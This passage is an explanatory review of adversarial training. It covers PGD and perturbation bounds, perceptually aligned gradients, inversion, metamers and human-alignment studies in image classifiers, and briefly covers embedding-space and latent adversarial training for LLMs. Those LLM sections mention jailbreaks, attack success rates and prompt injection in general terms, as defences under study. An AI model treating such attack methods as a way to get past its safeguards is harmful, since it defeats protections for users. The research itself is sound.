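# How adversarial training changes representations, in image classifiers and in language models

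## What is adversarial training, and how is a change of representation measured?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Researchers developed it in the 2010s for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a label such as "panda". As a side effect, classifiers trained this way come to rely on patterns that people can recognise. In the 2020s several groups began to train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, in a similar way, usually by altering the numbers inside the model instead of the input text. This training may well make a language model harder to attack, but whether it changes the model's inner workings as it does those of image classifiers is a separate question that requires different methods to answer.

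### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". The researchers took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The changes were barely visible, but they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a whole row of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right when the digits had adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller. The same altered image often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different pictures, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

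An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an attacker changes one pixel by 3 and another by 4, the change has size 4 in the L∞ norm and 5 in the L2 norm.

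*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up. Suppose a network's score is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights of average size 0.1, and the attacker shifts every input by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by 1 if there are 1,000 inputs and by 100 if there are 100,000, even though each input still shifts by only 0.01. Random noise lacks this effect because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

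### The min-max objective

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. The goal is to

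**minimise over θ the average, over all pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].**

The goal of the inner maximization is to find the most damaging change an attacker could make within the bound, and the goal of the outer minimization is to find weights for which even that change does little damage. In practice, the program alternates between the two for each batch of pictures. It searches for damaging perturbations, then updates the weights as though the perturbed pictures were ordinary training data.

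The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the input gradient, which records how the loss changes with each part of the input. Take a "picture" of three pixels with brightnesses 120, 64 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, an L∞ bound of 8 and a step size of 2. The search starts at a random point inside the bound, say 127, 61 and 200. Suppose the input gradient there is +0.4, −0.1 and −0.02. Only the signs count, so the first pixel goes up by 2 and the others go down by 2, which gives 129, 59 and 198. But the first pixel may not stray more than 8 from its original 120, so the method pulls it back to 128. That pulling back is the "projection". The point is now 128, 59 and 198, and the next step starts from there with a fresh gradient. (Since the attacker is raising the loss, the method is really ascent, but the name has stuck.)

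Mądry and colleagues used these settings, with seven steps per picture, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step attack. Adversarial training therefore made the network partly robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

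The strength of the inner search strongly affects how robust the network becomes. When the same researchers trained networks against a single large gradient step, the networks learned to handle that step but showed no resistance to PGD. PGD appears to be close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. The researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures, and the final losses for each picture clustered tightly. Training with random noise is not a substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network with no special training. Adversarial training reduced the figure to 17.9%.

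### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called the network's activation at that layer. A representation is the way these activations encode something about the input, such as the presence of fur or the fact that a sentence is a request. Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures that produced a high value for a random combination of these numbers had as much in common as pictures that produced a high value for a single number. Researchers therefore tend to treat an activation as a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and to look for meaningful directions in that space rather than for a meaning in each number.

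Modern language models are transformers. They first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each, called its embedding. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the later layers as adding to a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back. For example, if the embedding is (1, 0) and the first two layers add (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.3), the residual stream becomes (1.1, 0.8). Real residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. There are still more features to store than a layer has dimensions, and models seem to store them by letting them overlap, which is called superposition.

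### Why perturbations of text happen inside the model

PGD makes small changes to its input, such as raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121. It can't be applied directly to text, because a word can only be kept or replaced with a different one. An attacker can still search through replacement tokens, but the search is slow. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the common search method runs the model hundreds of thousands of times to produce one attack, so it is poorly suited to the inner loop of training.

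Researchers get around this by perturbing the embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did so with small text classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and Xhonneux and colleagues extended the method to chat models. In their version, the attacker may add to each token's embedding any vector of L2 length up to ε, which they set at 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings. Their training needed 299 times less computation than the earlier method based on token search. The attacker usually looks for a perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer more likely, whereas the attacker of an image classifier typically accepts any error.

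The perturbation can also be applied to activations in a layer after the embeddings, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) do in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They call this latent adversarial training (LAT). They reason that deeper layers hold more abstract versions of the concepts a model works with, so a small perturbation there may cause a failure that a search through inputs would miss. They use these perturbations in training as a stand-in for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and don't expect real attackers to modify activations directly.

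A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so Miyato and colleagues presented their method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence. Xhonneux and colleagues later found, in five chat models, that resistance to perturbed embeddings carries over to attacks made of text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave a first theoretical account. For a much simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, they proved an upper limit on the error under input attacks, and that limit falls as the training ε grows.

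This benefit does not carry over to every setting. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of embedding perturbation as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model is processing. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time with embedding perturbation, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of ordinary text. The test covered only one model and one kind of attack.

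A bound on activations also means less than a bound on pixels, and an ε of 8 on pixels can't be compared directly with an ε on a residual stream. All pixels share one scale, but each number in an activation can have its own typical range, so the same ε may be trivial for one and enormous for another. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling to correct for this and saw no clear difference in results. A network can also make the bound ineffective by increasing the size of its activations, which makes a fixed perturbation relatively smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen when they perturbed hidden layers, and Miyato and colleagues prevented it by keeping the embeddings at a standard scale.

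### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt, or to a model's settings, that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack. Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Test sets such as *HarmBench* (2024), which has 510 harmful behaviours, give researchers a common list of requests.

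Attack success rates from different studies are less comparable than they look, because studies differ in what they count, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose each attempt at the same attack on the same model has a 10% chance of working. A study that allows one attempt per request reports 10%, while a study that allows ten and counts any success reports about 65%. Judges also make errors. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked some of their automatic judge's verdicts by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks may have been failures. Some samples are also small. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on 40 requests, so a single request shifts the rate by 2.5 percentage points. It is much safer to compare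 rates within one study, where the judge and rules are the same, than across studies.

### Tools for looking inside

Attack success rate measures only a model's outputs. A low rate can occur whether training has changed the model's internals thoroughly or has only suppressed a behaviour while leaving intact what produces it. Researchers use a variety of tools to tell these cases apart.

**Input gradients** show which parts of an input a network responds to, and in an image model people can look at them directly. Changing a picture step by step along the gradient of a class score makes it grainy if the network had ordinary training, but makes it start to resemble the class if the network had adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) call this effect perceptually aligned gradients in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

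**Inverting a representation** means adjusting the pixels of noise or an unrelated picture until the model's activations match those for a chosen picture. If the result looks like the chosen picture, the activations preserve what a person would see in it.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from one layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea and found that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

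**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an early example from a text model, Miyato and colleagues used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, to compare word embeddings in a classifier of film reviews. The embeddings of "good" and "bad" started out close, at 0.361, because the two words fit the same places in a sentence. Adversarial training increased the distance to 0.463, which makes sense given the words' opposite meanings, while random perturbations increased it only to 0.377.

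**Singular value decomposition** finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, and how much each direction accounts for. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied it to the differences between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, to see how many directions represent the distinction.

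A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use it to try to separate features that superposition has mixed together, then infer what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it.

**Circuits** are the pathways by which parts of a network pass information to one another. Tracing them is slow. Elhage and colleagues began with simplified transformers of at most two layers.

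**Retraining** tests whether a removed behaviour returns. If a few examples are enough to bring it back, the earlier training probably hid it rather than erasing it. Sheshadri and colleagues used this test on models they had trained to forget certain knowledge.

Researchers have used largely different tools on image models and language models. They use input gradients and inversion mainly on image models, where a person can look at the result and judge it. A gradient on a token embedding is a list of thousands of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at it. Studies of language models rely on retraining and on directions related to refusal, and image classifiers have no refusals to examine. Even Casper and colleagues, who applied latent adversarial training to an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, scored all three on their behaviour and did not compare their representations.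 It is therefore unclear whether findings from such different measurements can support a comparison between image models and language models.

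## What do adversarially trained image models learn, and how human-like is it?

Adversarially trained image classifiers respond mainly to edges, shapes and markings that people can see, while ordinary classifiers also respond strongly to patterns that look like noise. Researchers found this between 2018 and 2020, mostly by generating images from the networks and looking at them. Later experiments, in which larger groups of people classified such images, suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision but leaves a large gap, and that making a network more robust does not reliably narrow that gap.

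### Input gradients and large perturbations

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, into a few broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". For each test image, they computed the input gradient and displayed it as an image, only rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other visible features of the object. Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen something similar shortly before, on digits and characters, in networks trained to have small input gradients.

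A gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, so the researchers also followed it for many steps, using PGD to raise the loss on test pictures with a much larger perturbation bound than in training. On Restricted ImageNet they trained with an L2 bound of 1 and then let the perturbation grow to 40. The two bounds were 0.314 and 4.7 on CIFAR-10, and 1.5 and 4 on MNIST (pixel values run from 0 to 1). With ordinary networks the pictures only became noisier, while with adversarially trained networks they often came to look like a different class. Blending the original with the altered picture also gave plausible intermediate stages, which at the time mainly networks built to generate images could produce.

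If an altered dog looks like a bird to a person as well, the label "bird" is no longer clearly a mistake. Tsipras and colleagues accept this, and point out that nobody could train a network to withstand such large perturbations, because they can change what the picture shows. The pictures also help to rule out the worry that these networks, like some other defences, seem strong only because their gradients are useless to an attacker, who could still succeed by other means. Following the gradients of these networks can turn a dog into something people recognise as a bird, so their robustness probably has a different source.

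Kaur and colleagues asked whether only adversarial training produces the effect. They tested randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging an ordinary network's scores over many noisy copies of a picture. The noise on each pixel value had standard deviation σ = 0.5. The network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer architecture, trained on noisy ImageNet pictures. In the main experiments, it had never seen an adversarial example. The team moved each picture towards a chosen class in steps, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, up to an L2 distance of 40 from the original.

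The results resembled the chosen class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network, so the effect seems to come with robustness in general. The reasons were unclear at the time. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one picture of a "solar dish" showed several overlapping dishes. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, the method tended to scatter features of the class across the picture, while with σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object.

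### Recovering pictures from activations

Gradients show what a network is sensitive to. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at what its activations preserve. They took the activations of the last layer before the class scores, written R(x), and trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet and on the whole of ImageNet, with an L2 bound of 3 for the robust versions. To invert a representation, they chose a source picture x₁ and a target picture x₂ and searched for the change δ to the source that

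**minimises ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.**

The search ran for 10,000 steps with almost no limit on the size of δ. In an ordinary network, it easily found a picture whose activations nearly matched the target's, but the picture often still looked like the source. So two pictures with nothing visible in common can have almost identical activations in the network's last layer. In a robust network, the search produced a picture that looked like the target, even when it started from random noise.

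This result does not follow trivially from training the network to change its output little under small perturbations, because the training also changed how it treats pictures that are far apart. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by limiting how far the search could move from the source. A small movement was enough to get close to the target's activations in the ordinary network, but in the robust network the limit had to be far larger than the training bound of 3. Inversion also worked for photographs of classes missing from the training data and for structured random patterns, so the activations hold more than the training labels required.

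Engstrom and colleagues also picked single numbers within the representation and adjusted a picture for 200 steps to make the chosen number as large as possible. In the ordinary networks the results were mostly meaningless to a person. In the robust networks, increasing a given number tended to bring out the same recognisable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting picture. Test photographs that naturally gave a high value for that number showed the feature as well. The researchers added no rules favouring smooth or natural-looking images. Earlier work had used such rules to make pictures from ordinary networks clearer, but they make it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the rules.

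Individual numbers therefore seem more meaningful in robust networks than Szegedy and colleagues found them to be in ordinary ones. But Engstrom and colleagues did not compare them with random combinations of numbers, which may be just as easy to recognise in a robust network. These pictures also cannot show whether robust networks rely less on superposition.

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, instead trained a second network to turn activations back into pictures. A simple design that mirrored the classifier reconstructed pictures better from robust activations than from ordinary ones. This is useful support for the earlier inversion results because the method doesn't depend on the classifier's gradients during inversion.

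### Generating and editing pictures with a classifier

A classifier can generate pictures if climbing the gradient of a class score adds features of that class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this with the same kind of ResNet-50. For each class, they computed the average of the training pictures and how the pixels vary together, then drew a random blurry starting picture with the same statistics. They then took 60 PGD steps to raise the class score, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the starting picture on ImageNet. Their ImageNet classifier, trained with a bound of 3, was only 45% accurate, but it produced recognisable pictures for a wide range of the 1,000 classes.

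On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures beat those of BigGAN, then the leading image generator, on one measure of quality and did much worse on another. They scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the pictures with confidence. BigGAN scored 233.1, and real training photographs scored 331.9. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and where lower is better, the robust classifier scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues offer the convincing explanation that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples that also work on the scoring classifier, raising its confidence. The Inception Score therefore overstates how realistic the pictures are. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier scored below BigGAN even on the Inception Score, at 7.5 against 9.22.

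The same procedure can edit pictures. By raising a class score while penalising changes elsewhere, the researchers filled in missing regions, turned sketches into photograph-like images, and sharpened small pictures. Sharpening was only slightly better than ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of error (21.53 against 21.30 decibels), though the results looked crisper where the picture held information about the class. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to add or remove stripes. This worked with a classifier trained under an L2 bound of 5 but failed with one trained under an L∞ bound, which appeared to associate horses with blue sky. A network can still rely on the background after adversarial training, because the training only discourages the use of patterns that an attacker can erase with a small change, and a blue sky is too large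 a feature to erase that way.

Dedicated generators are now far better than this method, but robust gradients can still help them. Diffusion models generate a picture by removing noise step by step, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when that classifier is adversarially trained.

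### Transfer to new tasks

Pictures that look right to researchers may have no practical use. A more objective test is whether a robust network's activations are useful for tasks it was not trained on. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet and then tested them on 12 other collections of pictures. They adapted the networks to each collection in two ways. The "fixed-feature" method froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its last-layer activations, while the "full-network" method continued training all the weights. The figures below show the percentage of pictures classified correctly for six of the 12 collections.

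| New task | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ordinary | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |

The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself but matched or beat the ordinary ones on almost every other dataset. They gained 14 and 21 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets with fixed features, but almost nothing on flowers and pets. Training all the weights removes most of the advantage, which suggests that ordinary networks can learn what they lack this way. The robust networks also had an extra setting to tune, the bound ε, though the team chose its value on one set of training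 runs and measured accuracy on another.

The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that fine detail was the reason. If two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by less than ε, a network trained to ignore changes up to size ε will fail to separate them. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they contain little fine detail. When the team shrank the images in all 12 datasets to that size and enlarged them again, almost all the datasets did best with larger values of ε, as CIFAR had. A larger ε therefore seems to make a network favour coarse features, which helps only when those features are enough to tell the classes apart.

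Among six architectures trained for the same level of robustness (ε = 3), those that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10. The best reached 66.1% on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after full training, while an ordinary network with 77.3% on ImageNet reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10. Robust networks also transferred better than networks trained on pictures with altered textures, another method for making a classifier rely more on shape. The researchers do not claim to know why robust features transfer well.

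### Changing what people see

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers themselves judged whether a picture looked right. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a stricter test. If a robust network and a person rely on similar features, a perturbation that changes the network's answer should change the person's too. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10, and perturbed pictures with each version without any human guidance. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

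Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but with perturbations of L2 size 30 from the network trained with a bound of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When these perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category, with the same limit on the total change, had no effect. Results were similar when the starting image was a photograph from the internet (55%) or pure noise (70%), and varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

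A perturbation of size 30 is visible. If it is spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 pixel values, it changes each one by about 8% of the brightness range, ten times as much as the perturbations used in training. This is still well short of the usual distance between two photographs, but it can make most viewers see a picture of a dog as a crab. Fooling people took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling a second network of the same type, which Gaziv and colleagues had trained separately so that the attack was not tailored to it.

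A strong enough attack can change what a picture shows, so that people also give the "wrong" answer. An error under such an attack may not be a failure of the model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore includes a human evaluation alongside its study of how robustness grows with scale. 100% robust accuracy may be the wrong target if some attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels.

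### Where networks and people diverge

Gaziv and colleagues looked for changes that matter to both people and networks, so their experiment would miss changes that matter only to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for those changes in their 2023 paper, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a given stage of a network. Their method resembles the inversion of Engstrom and colleagues, but they always started from noise, covered many stages of the network, and had participants judge the results. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random pictures match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original. Participants then sorted the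 metamers into 16 categories.

For ten networks with ordinary training, people recognised metamers from early stages but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to depend less on texture gave similar results. Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison were clearly more recognisable than those from ordinary networks, but people still failed to recognise many from the late stages. The true gap between the networks and people is probably larger than the measured one, because people choosing among 16 options can guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

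Two controls help to show why adversarial training has this benefit. Training on random perturbations of the same size brought no comparable benefit, so the perturbations have to be adversarial. The findings of Kaur and colleagues need not conflict with this, because randomised smoothing uses much heavier noise and averages the classifier's predictions over it. Favouring smooth pictures during the search made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, so removing grainy detail explains at most part of the benefit.

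Across 26 networks of all kinds, more robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings), but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two versions of AlexNet, made robust through changes to their architecture, withstood attacks equally well, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. Something about adversarial training that robustness scores don't measure seems to make representations more human-like.

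Feather and colleagues found the same overall pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. In these networks, a fixed first step modelled on the inner ear converts the sound wave into a cochleagram, a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations of the cochleagram had more recognisable metamers than networks trained on perturbations of the sound wave. The effect of adversarial training on a model's representations can therefore depend on where in the model the perturbations are applied, at least in these two architectures.

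The most recent test compares how models and people assign pictures to one of two categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four strong ImageNet classifiers, all trained with an L∞ bound of 4/255, and searched for pictures that two of them confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". An image generator produced the candidates, so most contained something that looked like an object. Sixty participants chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

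Each classifier agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The two classifiers used to make each picture disagree about it, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average agreement across all four classifiers has to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. Simulated answers based on any one classifier's predictions agreed with that classifier about 86% to 88% of the time, so a human-like classifier would have stood out.

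A fairer estimate of the gap comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with a given participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 averaged 73.2%. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more, which is consistent with the metamer results. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday photographs would presumably be higher. People may also have blind spots that nobody can search for in the same way.

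Robust networks may still be closer to people than ordinary ones are. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust classifiers, but they cite earlier work on digits and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed. They attribute the remaining gap between robust networks and people to the fact that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of the training images. Beyond that distance, the training objective doesn't directly specify where one category should end and another begin.

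*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares networks with people by measuring the dimension of the set of pictures that a network confidently labels "dog", for example. The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways to alter such a picture without losing the label. For ordinary networks it is orders of magnitude higher than for the natural pictures that people recognise as dogs, so these networks confidently label as "dog" an enormous range of pictures that no person would. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell. More robust networks were therefore closer to people by this measure, even though greater robustness did not predict recognisable metamers or agreement with people's choices.

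Comparisons with animal brains are also mixed. Gaziv and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robust networks resembled the primate visual system more closely than ordinary networks did. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks were very similar to one another but not to recordings from V4 and IT, two visual areas of the macaque brain. Adversarial training may lead different architectures to learn similar representations that differ from the brain's.

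Robust networks are better at judging how similar two pictures look. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, to measure the similarity of two pictures by comparing the activations they produce. After adversarial fine-tuning without labels, this measure outperformed existing ones that had no training on the task. With further training, it matched the best available measures and was hard to attack. For example, a small perturbation could make ordinary measures useless for detecting explicit images, while the robust one stayed accurate. These results are compatible with the disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found, because judging similarity and assigning categories are different tasks.

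### The costs, and the choice of bound

Accuracy on unaltered pictures, called clean accuracy, falls as the training bound grows. Tsipras and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 for several L∞ bounds. In each row below, the attacker has the same bound at test time as in training.

| Bound (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
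| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on harder tasks. Engstrom and colleagues' robust networks, trained with an L2 bound of 3, scored 92.4% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 98.0% for ordinary training. On the full 1,000 classes, they scored 57.9%, compared with 76.1%. With very small training sets, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits.

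Tsipras and colleagues argued that the trade-off may be unavoidable, and proved that it is in a simple artificial task. Each example has one reliable feature that gives the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each barely better than chance. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 in the direction of the right answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can move the average to 0.03 in the wrong direction, making a classifier that relies on it wrong more than 99% of the time. The reliable feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse it, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras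 and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% or more on this task is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real photographs don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because images from different classes in the standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both. It attributes the trade-off to current training methods, which means better methods could remove it. This is partly compatible with the theorem, which shows that a trade-off can exist but not that it must exist on the usual benchmarks. In practice, training methods have not yet eliminated the gap.

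The gap has narrowed, though. Swin-L, the most accurate of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, classifies 79.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. It gets 62.3% right under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, when each pixel value may change by at most 4 levels out of 255 (an L∞ bound of 4/255). ResNet-101, a smaller classifier in the same group, gets 71.0% right without the attack and 42.2% with it. Both accuracies on unaltered pictures are far above the 2019 figure of 57.9%, although Swin-L is a much larger network and the bounds are of different types. The attack still defeats Swin-L on more than a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

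The bound also affects how human-like the network becomes, and a larger one is not always better. Gaziv and colleagues found that a network trained with an L2 bound of 1 matched people less well than one trained with a bound of 3. Raising the bound to 10 did not clearly improve the match further, and perturbations from that network had less effect on people relative to their size. Some uses need very little robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) generates pictures with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low bound to keep its clean accuracy high. Santurkar and colleagues got almost the same pictures on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 1 as with 0.5. A claim that robust networks have human-like features should therefore specify the bound, norm and test, since each can change the result.

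## Why does robustness align gradients with human perception?

Small perturbations can erase many of the patterns that ordinary classifiers use, so a robust classifier has to rely on the patterns that survive. These are often coarse enough for people to see, which is probably the main reason its gradients look meaningful. Experiments support the first part of this explanation well. It is less clear why the surviving patterns look like dogs or birds rather than just large blobs. Researchers have tried to answer this by studying the geometry of classifiers and of natural images.

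### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness using an artificial task that also shows how adversarial training changes the direction of a gradient. The label is +1 or −1, one strong feature matches it 95% of the time, and many weak features each predict it barely better than chance. For example, there could be 400 weak features, each equal to 0.15 times the label plus random noise with a variance of 1.

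The noise in the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.3, the first classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

These classifiers are linear: they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, so the input gradient is the list of weights. The averaging classifier has a gradient of 1/400 for every weak feature and zero for the strong one. The most accurate classifier uses all the features, with a weight of about 2.94 on the strong feature and 0.3 on each weak one, but the weak features still account for about 80% of the gradient's squared length. Adversarial training sets all 400 weak weights to zero, because under attack each weak feature points to the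 wrong class on average (0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15), and any weight on it raises the loss. If the features were pixels, the most accurate classifier's gradient would look like a bright dot in a haze covering the whole picture, and adversarial training would leave only the dot.

Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a standard type of linear classifier, using slightly more informative weak features (0.2 instead of 0.15 when there are 400). Ordinary training puts at least half of the weight vector's squared length on the weak features, while adversarial training puts none on them. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, but adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε.

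The toy model explains why a robust gradient concentrates on fewer features, but not why people recognise those features. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore small pixel changes, so training a network to ignore them makes it more like a person. But even a network that ignored every small change that people ignore could still respond to large patterns that mean nothing to people.

### Separating the features in photographs

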